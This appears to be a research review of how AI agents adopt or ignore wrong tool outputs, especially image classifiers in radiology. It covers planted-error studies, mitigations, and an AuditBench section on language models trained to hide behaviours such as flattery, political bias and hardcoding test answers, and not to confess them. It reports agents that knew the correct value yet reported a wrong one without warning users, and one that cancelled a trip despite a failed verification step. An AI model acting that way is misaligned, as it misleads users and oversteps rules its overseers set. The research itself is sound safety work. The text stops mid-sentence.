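With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, these figures imply overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group did as well. Its members had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

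The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Other studies support the direction of the effect, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancer.

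### Planted errors in three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026) tested 14 language models for similar behaviour. The researchers let each agent call a real tool, then changed the part of the output that the answer depended on. None of the tools was a classifier. The closest was a sub-agent, another language model that reads a document and returns a summary, because the agent cannot easily recompute the sub-agent's answer.

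| Tool | Task | Example of a plausible error | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | a former German chancellor given as the current one | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | summaries of 45 papers and novels | a paper based on one technique described as using another | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 sums | a result multiplied or divided by 1.01 to 2, half of them with the sign reversed | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

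The figures are averages over the 14 models, and the override rate covers only the items a model had usually got right alone.

Agents also accepted errors that should have been obvious. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers more often, 36.9% of the time, perhaps because an invented name at least fits the question.

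Following a summary is often the right thing to do, so the sub-agent results need careful interpretation. The agents saw only the summary. They adopted 24.0% of the false claims about papers published before the agents' training ended and 55.4% of those about newer papers. For the newer papers, most agents had little to check the summary against.

In a harder test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that only the sub-agent had read. With a correct report from the sub-agent, they were right 99.2% of the time. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report to support a wrong option, agents chose that option 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but the models alone averaged only 40.3% on these four-option questions, so some of the answers they were counted as knowing were probably lucky guesses. An agent that hasn't read the text can't do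 much better than trust the report. The same is true of an agent that passes a DNA sequence to a specialist model and has no other way to interpret it.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence of bad judgement, because the models could do most of the sums themselves. The four GPT models scored between 85.2% and 93.6% without the tool, yet accepted its wrong result on 49% to 60% of the sums they could do. The agents were told to use the tool, which may have discouraged them from working the sums out.

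Agents mainly caught errors that were easy to see. They adopted 14.7% of wrong results when the sign was also wrong, but 56.3% when the sign was right. Similarly, they adopted 13.0% of wrong additions and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. A wrong label from a classifier is more like a wrong logarithm, because it is hard to spot.

Planted errors are also designed to change the agent's answer, while many real errors leave it unchanged. *ToolGate* (2026) examined mistakes that tools made on their own while helping an agent answer questions about images. In 309 calls, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer just before the call was right. The answer became wrong after 43 of those calls (13.9%). These results come from one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, and another model judged which tool outputs were wrong, so the comparison with planted errors is rough. It still suggests that adoption rates from planted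 errors overstate how much accuracy an agent loses in ordinary use.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Agents often notice that something is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, nearly every model made more calls to the code executor when its results were corrupted. The extra calls didn't help much, because the researchers applied the same distortion to every call on a given problem. Likewise, a frozen classifier returns the same wrong label when it is sent the same image again, and an agent could mistake the repeated label for confirmation.

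The models' written reasoning shows the doubts directly. The researchers looked at runs in which two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had answered with a wrong result from the code executor.

| Model | Reasoning questioned the return | Reasoning mentioned the correct value | Answer warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0 of 355 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.0% | 64.2% | 12 of 173 |

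The first column overstates the doubts somewhat, because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The second is harder to dismiss, because in most of these runs the agent wrote the correct number in its reasoning and still reported the wrong one. Figures for the GPT and Gemini models are mostly lower, but their providers release only summaries of the reasoning, and often none.

Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong result from search or the code executor included a warning about it. Without Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in about half of its answers containing a wrong search result, the share was 1.5%. The required format left room for a warning because it fixed only the last line of the response.

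Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found the same gap between noticing and acting in a different kind of test. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, so that the agent should carry out one and should decline or ask a question in the other. In three of the eight categories, the agent could discover the problem only from a tool's return. In 74% of the failures in those categories, the agent went ahead after a tool had already returned the evidence. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, where agents handled both tasks correctly in only 28% of pairs.

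In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, an agent had to reconcile a user's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs, and the location log placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. The agent's data-checking tool compared only the timestamps. Gemini 3 Flash called it, got a positive result and reported that the records were fully aligned. None of the models that Liu and colleagues examined questioned the distance. Some suggested that the user was probably in transit, which is more plausible than Liu and colleagues imply, because 7 km in ten minutes is an ordinary speed for a car. Gemini made the clearer mistake of treating a check of the timestamps as a check of the whole record. An agent makes the same mistake if it takes a low pneumonia score to mean that the lungs are healthy.

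Agents can also proceed without a verdict. In one case, the instructions said not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller, but the tool only returned server errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried it several times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called it and used a different lookup as its own check.

### Attempts to reduce adoption

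*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* also tested ways to make agents more careful, starting with the prompt. Six of the models were given one added instruction at a time. With no added instruction, the six adopted 75.4% of plausible errors from search, 39.0% from the sub-agent and 40.2% from the code executor. The table shows each instruction's effect in percentage points, first on adoption of wrong tool results and then on accuracy when the results were correct.

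| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the return with what you already know | −5.3 / −3.3 | −9.8 / −4.5 | −9.0 / +0.2 |
| If the return conflicts with what you know, make a different follow-up check | −4.0 / −0.1 | −4.0 / +1.8 | −9.8 / +0.1 |
| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | −2.9 / −0.9 | −1.0 / −1.8 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

Asking for a comparison reduced adoption of wrong results the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also led agents to reject some correct results. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, which is a generous assumption, the instruction would help with search only when the results are right less than about 62% of the time, and with the sub-agent only below about 69%. Most classifiers worth attaching to an agent are right more often than that.

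Asking for a follow-up check did not have this drawback, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. The check needs a second source, so an agent with one classifier could look at the image itself or read the patient's notes, but calling the classifier again would not be enough.

Reliability labels had little effect. The researchers attached a label to each wrong search result and told the agents to consider it. A "low" reliability label cut adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label, and "high" made no clear difference. Numerical labels worked no better. Adoption differed by only 2.3 points between stated reliabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, and that gap could be chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the instruction, the labels had no significant effect.

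Further training did not solve the problem either. Three open models went through four kinds of training on search questions:

- Fine-tuning on successful runs with correct returns lowered accuracy with correct returns in all three models. For GPT-OSS-20B it also raised adoption of wrong ones by 12 points. Adding runs in which a model had resisted a wrong return did not fix this.
- Preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses to the same wrong return and favours the one that resists it, lowered adoption by between 1.1 and 4.8 points.
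- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether the return was right or wrong, changed adoption by −2.5, +2.4 and +0.8 points, all within the noise.

These experiments were small. The fine-tuning used at most 258 example runs, the preference training 327 pairs, and the reinforcement learning 904 prompts. The results show that a small amount of standard training is not enough, but provide little evidence about larger amounts. When the researchers trained a fourth model, Gemma 4 12B, to imitate a teacher model, its accuracy with correct returns fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

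The last method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on these activations. It distinguished correct from corrupted code-executor results almost perfectly, even in runs where the agent had accepted the result. They then shifted the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results, a technique called activation steering. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted results from 23% to 29%. A shift four times as large cut adoption to 3%, but also cut accuracy with *correct* results from 100% to 10%. In Gemma 4 31B, the small shift lowered accuracy on corrupted results from 17% to 7%.

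The near-perfect detection may not carry over to classifier errors. A model can roughly estimate a sum, so its activations can reflect a mismatch between its estimate and the tool's result. It has no comparable estimate of a DNA sequence's function unless it already knows something about the sequence.

### A radiology agent with a false finding

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) is a small pilot that comes closer to the case of an image classifier. It tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. The agent first answered from the image alone. It could then call an image-analysis tool, which returned the opposite of the true finding, and had to answer again. The tool was simulated, so Roy and colleagues controlled exactly when it was wrong.

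One study counted errors of commission, in which an agent gave up an answer it had got right on its own. In a separate condition, the agent received the classifier's false claim in a message attributed to a radiologist.

| Model, from weakest to strongest tier | Correct from the image alone | Gave up a correct answer after the false tool return | Gave up a correct answer after the radiologist's claim |
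|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

Commission errors after a false tool return fell steeply from the weakest model tier to the strongest. Part of the drop is an artefact, because Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases and could not be misled in the other seven. It gave up its answer in 3 of the 8 cases where it saw the false finding (37.5%), which leaves the order of the four models unchanged.

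Opus 5's resistance to wrong results came more from disregarding the tool than from telling good results from bad ones. Roy and colleagues also ran the agent with a tool that returned the true finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 4 of 20 for Haiku 4.5.

As with the Qwen models, users would not have learned of the problem from the answer. The agents' one-sentence explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false claim, and most cited the image to support the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normal curve of the diaphragm, but after the radiologist's claim it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image.

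Instructing the models to verify automated findings against the image lowered the rate from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's rate stayed at 7.7%. With so few cases, none of these drops was significant after correction for multiple tests.

### The same claim from a radiologist

Every model, including Opus 5, changed answers in response to the claim attributed to a radiologist. Whenever an agent gave up an answer because of the tool, it also gave up that answer when the radiologist disagreed. The difference between the tool and radiologist conditions was statistically significant for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, even after correction. Two other wordings of the radiologist's message gave the same pattern, though Opus 5's rate was 53.8% with one of them.

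Roy and colleagues could not separate the source of the claim from the way it arrived, so their result doesn't show that agents trust people more than machines. The tool's claim came as structured data that the agent had asked for, while the radiologist's came as plain text that it could not avoid reading. The radiologist's message may also have worked like a user insisting on an answer, and language models tend to agree with users. Separating these explanations would take two more conditions, one with a machine's finding sent as plain text and one with a radiologist's finding returned by a tool.

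*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found the opposite pattern for arithmetic. Agents adopted 40.2% of wrong results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same number in the prompt. Search results and summaries were about equally persuasive from either source. An agent that receives a number in the prompt is still expected to do the sum, whereas one with a code executor has already delegated it. Whether the agent does the work itself may therefore matter more than who supplies the claim.

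The pilot has other limits. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 cases but ran 20, so each rate is based on 13 to 18 cases. All four models come from one company, and their reasoning settings differed. The result is a reason to run the larger study, but it should not be taken as an estimate of how often these models fail.

### Believing a wrong tool and ignoring a right one

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies a language model that audits code with an analysis program, borrows two terms from research on people. Misuse is relying on an aid too much, and disuse is relying on it too little, often after false alarms. Haiku 4.5 in the pilot is an example of misuse, and Opus 5 comes close to disuse.

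The pilot's counts allow a rough comparison of how much each failure lowers accuracy. With the false tool, Haiku 4.5 got 3 of 20 questions right and Opus 5 got 12 of 18. Based on the number of answers that stayed the same, Haiku 4.5 could have got at most 19 of 20 right with a correct tool, and Opus 5 at most 14 of 18. The next table combines these figures for a tool that is sometimes right, assuming its errors are random.

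| How often the tool is right | Haiku 4.5, at most | Opus 5, at most | Copying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 72% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% | 90% |

Haiku 4.5 scored 90% without any tool, so it would lose accuracy in every row. Opus 5 scored 72% alone and would gain at most about five points, even from a tool that is 90% accurate. Opus 5 is safer with a poor tool but makes too little use of a good one. A test that includes only planted errors would rank it far ahead without measuring this weakness.

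Other agents have also ignored correct tools. *Meissa* (2026) describes a medical agent that used the chest X-ray tools from MedRAX. On one normal-looking X-ray, all six tools found nothing unusual, but the agent still reported a thickened, irregular airway. In Soni's ToolFailBench, it was mainly small models that ignored what a tool returned, but those tools returned facts such as share prices, which a model has little reason to dispute. Opus 5 had more reason to disagree, because it could see the image and had already given an answer.

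### Do stronger models judge better?

Among people, experience reduced automation bias without removing it. The evidence for language models is less consistent.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that larger models usually adopted fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 4 adopted 61.4% of the sub-agent's false claims at 12 billion parameters and 22.5% at 31 billion. But GPT-OSS adopted slightly more wrong results from the code executor at 120 billion parameters than at 20 billion (58.0% against 54.6%). Reasoning before answering helped both sizes of Qwen3 with all three tools. Stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) still adopted about half of the plausible search errors each. On questions they had answered correctly alone, they adopted between 33% and 40%. That test used only 90 questions and one run per question, so differences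 among the four mean little.

Skill at reading images probably doesn't explain the pilot's steep trend, because the models that resisted the tool most were the least accurate without it. Elsewhere, stronger models were no more resistant than weaker ones, and sometimes less. Wang and Vemuri's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models copied the graph classifier more than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did, and larger models used a weaker astronomy specialist as readily as small ones.

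Whether the agent answers before it sees the tool's output probably explains part of the disagreement. In the pilot, the agent wrote down its own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they are required to decide before seeing it, a technique called cognitive forcing. Wang and Vemuri's agents had to call a tool first, and those with the astronomy specialist generally didn't try the questions themselves. A strong model can use its own answer as evidence only if it has worked one out. But Haiku 4.5 also committed to an answer first and still gave it up 15 times out of 18, so answering first is not enough by itself to make a model keep its answer.

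How visible the error is also matters. *Meissa* reports that when a tool crashed, the agent still reached the right answer in 10 of 14 recoverable cases, using its remaining tools and its own reading of the image. In *AgentAbstain*, agents handled missing or broken tools much better than conflicting evidence. Unlike a crash, a wrong label can be mistaken for a finding, and to catch it the agent has to compare it with something else it knows about the patient. A larger model has an advantage only if that other evidence is available and the model checks it.

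## Improving the agent's use of classifiers without training it

A builder can improve the agent without training its underlying language model by changing the tool, the text in the agent's context or the harness. Rewording the tool's output takes the least effort. Rebuilding a tool so that one call does more work takes longer. Recording where the tool is right requires labelled cases, and a probe that decides for the agent requires both labelled cases and access to the language model's internal state.

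### Getting the evidence in front of the agent

The agent that Wang and Vemuri tested rarely saw the score meant to flag the graph classifier's likely errors, because getting it took a second call. If the tool had returned the score with the label, the agent would have seen it every time. Wang and Vemuri did not try this, and it would help only if the score predicts errors.

An agent can also work out the correct value from a tool's output and then fail to give it as its answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents running simulators that produce long reports. The harness either cut the report to a fixed length and pasted it into the context, or saved it to a file that the agent could open through a table of contents. Agents worked out the correct value about as often either way, but they gave it as their answer less often when the report was in a file. When an instruction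 named the report as the authoritative source, agents that had the correct value answered with it 99% of the time, and GPT-5.2 regained the accuracy it had with the pasted report.

Because a classifier can be wrong, such an instruction would in effect tell the agent to copy the classifier's output, mistakes included. A safer lesson for classifiers is to keep their output short enough to paste in full.

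*OpenVLHarness* (2026) rebuilds the harness around the tools. It defines tools by task, displays their outputs in a form the agent can inspect, and stores images and data for later turns. Performance improved broadly across 22 benchmarks and eight backbones, with no change to the backbones' weights.

None of this makes the agent better at judging the tool outputs it receives. Prompting the agent to verify outputs and labeling outputs with their reliability take just as little effort, but in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* they reduced how often agents adopted wrong outputs by at most ten points.

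### An agent that looks for hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison of tool designs, done as AI safety research. The researchers trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour and had an agent try to find it. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The researchers implanted the behaviour through example conversations or through invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the target not to confess, so each behaviour has four versions.

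The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Every tool set let it chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and 12 of the 13 included at least one other tool. Once the agent had written 25,000 tokens, the harness asked it for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool set.

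Three of the extra tools make the target write something other than an ordinary reply, where its training not to confess may have less effect. Text completion has the target continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling has it continue a reply whose opening words the agent supplies. Each tool came in two versions, one that handles a single prompt per call and one that handles many.

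| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one prompt per call | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies from the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, many prompts per call | 51.6% |
| User sampling, many prompts per call | 53.2% |
| Text completion, many prompts per call | 58.0% |

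These figures replace those that Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026, which were about 37% for the agent with chat alone and over 50% for the two best tools. They later found that part of the training data for half of the targets contained users' messages in place of the target's replies. They corrected the data, retrained those targets and reran everything, and the main result held.

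### Why good tools did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They collected a fixed set of outputs from every target and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt, asking for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Separately, a judge model that knew the behaviour decided whether each output pointed to it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap arises because the judge already knew the answer, and recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than finding the answer. The researchers offer three explanations for the rest.

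Agents often underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never called it. Running the tool on many prompts reliably revealed some behaviours, but agents with the plain version of the tool found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from work that would have succeeded. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Agents found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 of 64 without it. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults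 they did not have, and agents followed up these false confessions. A classifier with many false alarms could similarly lead a medical agent to investigate diseases the patient doesn't have.

The last explanation is that agents drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. A tool that lists active features inside the target returned entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents then asked the target general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for hardcoding. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

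### Many prompts in one call

The versions of the tool that worked best do the part of the job that agents neglected. The agent can give a hint, such as a topic, and chooses a batch size of 20 or 100. A second model writes that many different prompts, the tool runs the target on them, and the agent gets back all the prompts and responses. The second model is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain does not come from a more capable prompt writer.

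Part of the benefit probably comes from volume. The 25,000-token limit counts only what the agent writes, not what tools return. A batch of 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each can therefore add up to 12,800 tokens about the target while using almost none of the agent's budget. The comparison shows that the packaged tool is better for the agent, but not how much of the benefit comes from the variety of the prompts and how much from their number.

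The gains were also uneven. With text completion on many prompts, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of targets trained on documents. This setup's overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the targets trained on conversations. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tool sets did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Packaging helps an agent collect more of the evidence a tool can provide, so it cannot help on targets where the tool provides little.

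Packaging works slightly differently for a frozen classifier, because sending it the same image a hundred times returns the same scores. One call could instead score all of a patient's X-rays, old and new, or run the classifier on a thousand records and return a summary. Filtering the output also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of their interpretability tools in several stages, using trials on 12 of the targets to set the cut-offs. An X-ray tool could similarly return only the findings that score above their thresholds, but the agent would then not know when the score for a fracture was just below its threshold.

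### A specialist model that describes another model

Most of the tools in AuditBench are ways of prompting the target, but one is a specialist model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints for a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word from that model's activations.

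An agent that calls an activation oracle is much like one that calls an X-ray classifier. It cannot easily interpret the activations itself, and it receives a plausible sentence that may be wrong. In AuditBench, the tool ran 50 general prompts through the target and queried the oracle five times at each position in the text. The oracle was one of the two best tools that use the target's internal state, and it beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. One of its largest successes was with a target biased against AI regulation, where agents identified the bias in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and in one of 16 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that the oracle's answers were sometimes too general or too noisy to guide an investigation. Asking it five times shows how much its answers vary, but five similar answers could share a mistake.

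### A record of where the tool is right

An agent needs to know when a classifier is reliable, and packaging the classifier as a tool doesn't provide that information. A builder can test the classifier on labelled cases and put the results for each type of case in the tool's description. The description should also include the backbone model's results on the same cases without the tool, so the agent can tell which of the two is better.

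| Type of case | Classifier right | Backbone right alone | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about fluid around the lungs | 91% | 78% | 200 |
| Questions about fractures | 62% | 74% | 200 |
| X-rays taken at the bedside | 65% | 68% | 40 |

The agent must be able to recognise the type before it knows the answer. Wang and Vemuri's groups of papers would not work here, because they depend on the true labels. Small groups also make the estimates less certain. The margin of error on the classifier's 62% is about 7 points either way with 200 cases, but the margin on its 65% is about 15 points with 40 cases, so the last row gives no reason to prefer either source.

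In *ToolMem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) had an agent build a record of this kind from past use. The tools were text and image generators, which have strengths and weaknesses even though their tasks have no single right answer. After each task, a language model turned the task, the tool's output and a rating of that output into a short note on what the tool does well or badly. For example, a note could record that an image generator is good at drawing short text. The harness filed each note under one of four levels, from "proficient at" to "weak at", and merged or corrected older notes as new ones arrived. For a new task, it retrieved the 12 most relevant notes from each level.

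GPT-4o mini then predicted how well a tool would do on a new task, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the notes, its average error was 14.8% lower for text and 28.7% lower for images than with only general descriptions of the tools. For text, the notes helped mainly with weak tools. The error for the smallest text generator fell from 1.77 to 1.08, while the error for Llama 3 70B rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61. Without notes, the agent seems to have expected every tool to do well. Replacing the notes with raw past examples nearly doubled the error for Llama 3 70B.

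The agent also got better at choosing between two tools, going from 6% to 27% correct for text and from 9% to 33% for images. These scores count only tasks where one tool did better than the other, so choosing at random would score 50%. Predicted ties count as wrong, which probably explains most of the gap between the agent's scores and 50%. Xiao and colleagues do not compare their agent with a rule that always picks the tool that is better on average. Their biggest gain for text, from 7% to 62%, came from choosing between models with 110 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, where such a rule would probably have done very well.

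### Learning from past calls

A record of past calls can also help an agent make better ones. In *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each past call, such as whether the inputs had the correct format. Another model condensed the answers into guidance for each tool, including the tool's success rate, common issues and best practices. The guidance normally goes into the prompt, but the harness writes it into the tool's schema if one kind of failure dominates.

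Across three tool-use benchmarks, the guidance raised GPT-5 nano's pass rate from 70.8% to 79.3%, just above DeepSeek-V3 without guidance (78.9%). The tasks were to choose a tool, call it and write up the response, so the gain is better evidence that guidance helps an agent call tools properly than that it helps the agent question what they return.

*EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory on the MedRAX chest X-ray agent, whose six tools include the classifier with 18 scores. After each question, the backbone grades every one of its tool calls from −1 to 1 on five criteria. The harness stores each call's average grade with the tool's name, its inputs and tags describing the question. For a new question, the harness looks for up to three past questions with almost identical tags and shows the agent how useful each tool was on them.

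The benchmark has 2,500 questions with six options each.

| Backbone | Alone | With the X-ray tools | With tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | not reported | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

The memory added more than the tools did for both backbones with complete results, but the gains are small. By Kotawala's formula, a test of 2,500 questions can reliably detect a 2.6-point gain if the two agents differ on at most about 22% of questions, and a 1.2-point gain if they differ on fewer than 5%. When Li and colleagues split the questions into five parts and tested each part with a memory built from the other four, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 1.0 point on average but lost 1.6 points on two of the parts. With the memory that grew during testing, only 33% of questions had a match. If the memory didn't affect the other questions,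 the 1.2-point overall gain corresponds to about 3.6 points on the questions that had one.

It is less clear what the memory records. The grading prompt tells the backbone not to judge whether its final answer was correct. Two of the five criteria are whether a tool's output appears in the agent's reasoning and whether it fits the agent's answer. An agent that cites a wrong label in its reasoning and copies it into its answer would therefore give that call high marks on both. Li and colleagues tried a grader that had the true answers, and accuracy was almost the same (65.1% against 65.2%). They take this as evidence that the memory works without labels. It could also mean that the grades matter little and the benefit comes from seeing which tools and inputs the agent used on similar questions. Running the agent with shuffled grades would help separate these explanations.

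One change in the agent's behaviour looks doubtful. After asking a model that answers questions about images, the agent with the memory turned to the classifier 16% of the time, down from 29%, and asked the same model another question 18% of the time, up from 5%. Li and colleagues count this as better use of a reliable tool, but the classifier offered a more independent check than a second question to the same model.

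The memory also contains no figures on how well the backbone does alone. These would matter because the best advice for GPT-5.5 may often be to call neither of two specialist models that scored 28.7% and 39.5% on the benchmark by themselves, less than half of GPT-5.5's 82.4%.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

A good record of a tool's reliability helps only if the agent acts on it, and agents respond weakly to stated reliability. The harness can instead apply the record directly, as in the earlier one-line rule that leaves fractures to the backbone. Wang and Vemuri similarly conclude from their experiments that builders should engineer selective tool use and not expect it to come with larger backbones. A fixed rule is easy to apply and check, but it treats all cases of one type alike. A rule that suits some cases can therefore lower accuracy on the rest, as their graph gate did.

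A probe, a small classifier trained on the backbone's activations (its hidden state), can decide case by case whether to call the tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes how to build one. The researchers ran six open models without tools on 900 training tasks and marked a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict that mark from the hidden state at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe ranked a task that needed a tool above one that did not 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

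The harness uses the prediction to write the opening words of the model's response. If the probe predicts that the model doesn't need a tool, the response starts "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. Otherwise it starts with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. A builder can adjust the cut-off to save more or fewer tool calls. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

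Averaged over the six models, this removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The best prompt with a similar loss of accuracy removed only 4.2% of calls. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, so the researchers controlled their calls by forcing the first characters of either an answer or a tool call. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it announced tool calls but never made them.

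Other work helps to explain why this information doesn't affect the model's behaviour by itself. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces the decision to call to a single direction in the internal state, and finds the same mechanism in seven models from three families. Tools and instructions in the prompt push the model towards calling, and verbs such as "discuss" suppress that push. A decision that depends on a verb can easily fail to reflect whether the model is able to do the task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) extends the idea to agents that take many steps, by probing the internal state immediately before each action.

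### What a probe leaves out

The probe predicts whether the backbone would fail without the tool, not whether the tool would succeed. The difference hardly matters in the researchers' tests, where the tools are calculators, document searches and code runners, which return the right answer if the model calls them properly. But a classifier may fail on the same cases as the backbone.

In the earlier example of 100 X-ray questions, the backbone is right on 70 and the classifier on 80. A perfect probe would send the backbone's 30 failures to the classifier, which gets 20 of them right, so the system would score 90, the same as the perfect chooser. A less accurate probe might catch only 24 of the 30 failures and also send 14 of the backbone's 70 correct cases to the classifier. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the system gains 16 correct answers and loses 2, so it scores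 84 and calls the classifier 38 times instead of 100.

The same probe is almost useless with a poor classifier. If the classifier correctly answers only a third of the cases the backbone gets wrong and half of those it gets right, the system gains 8 correct answers and loses 7. A builder therefore needs to know how accurate the classifier is on the cases the probe sends to it, and can measure this with the same labelled cases that trained the probe.

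This kind of probe would be useful with AstroSage, the astronomy model that agents used in nearly every run even though their own backbone was far better. That backbone fails on only about 5 of the 152 questions, so an accurate probe would let the agent answer almost all of them without AstroSage. Nobody has reported testing this. The probe also predicts before the call, so it cannot help an agent judge a label that is already in its context.

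A probe needs the backbone's hidden state, which a builder can get from an open model running on their own machines but usually not from a commercial model accessed through an online service. With a commercial model, the harness can still apply a fixed rule based on measured accuracy.

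## Training the agent with its classifiers by reinforcement learning

A builder who runs an open model can also retrain it by reinforcement learning, which rewards its better attempts. Developers already train language models this way to use tools in general. In this case, the agent practises with the specialist models it will call once deployed, so it can learn from its results which one to follow on which kind of case. A tool description can state the same information, but agents respond weakly to stated reliability.

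### One training step

Two teams have trained chest X-ray agents like this. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, call their agent TEA-CXA, and Gan and colleagues call their method CSRL. Both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. One step works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a case whose answer is known. The attempts differ because the model samples its words.
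2. In each attempt, the model calls the tools, reads what they return and writes a final answer.
3. A program gives attempt *i* a reward *R*ᵢ, based mainly on the final answer.
4. The program compares the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt *i* is

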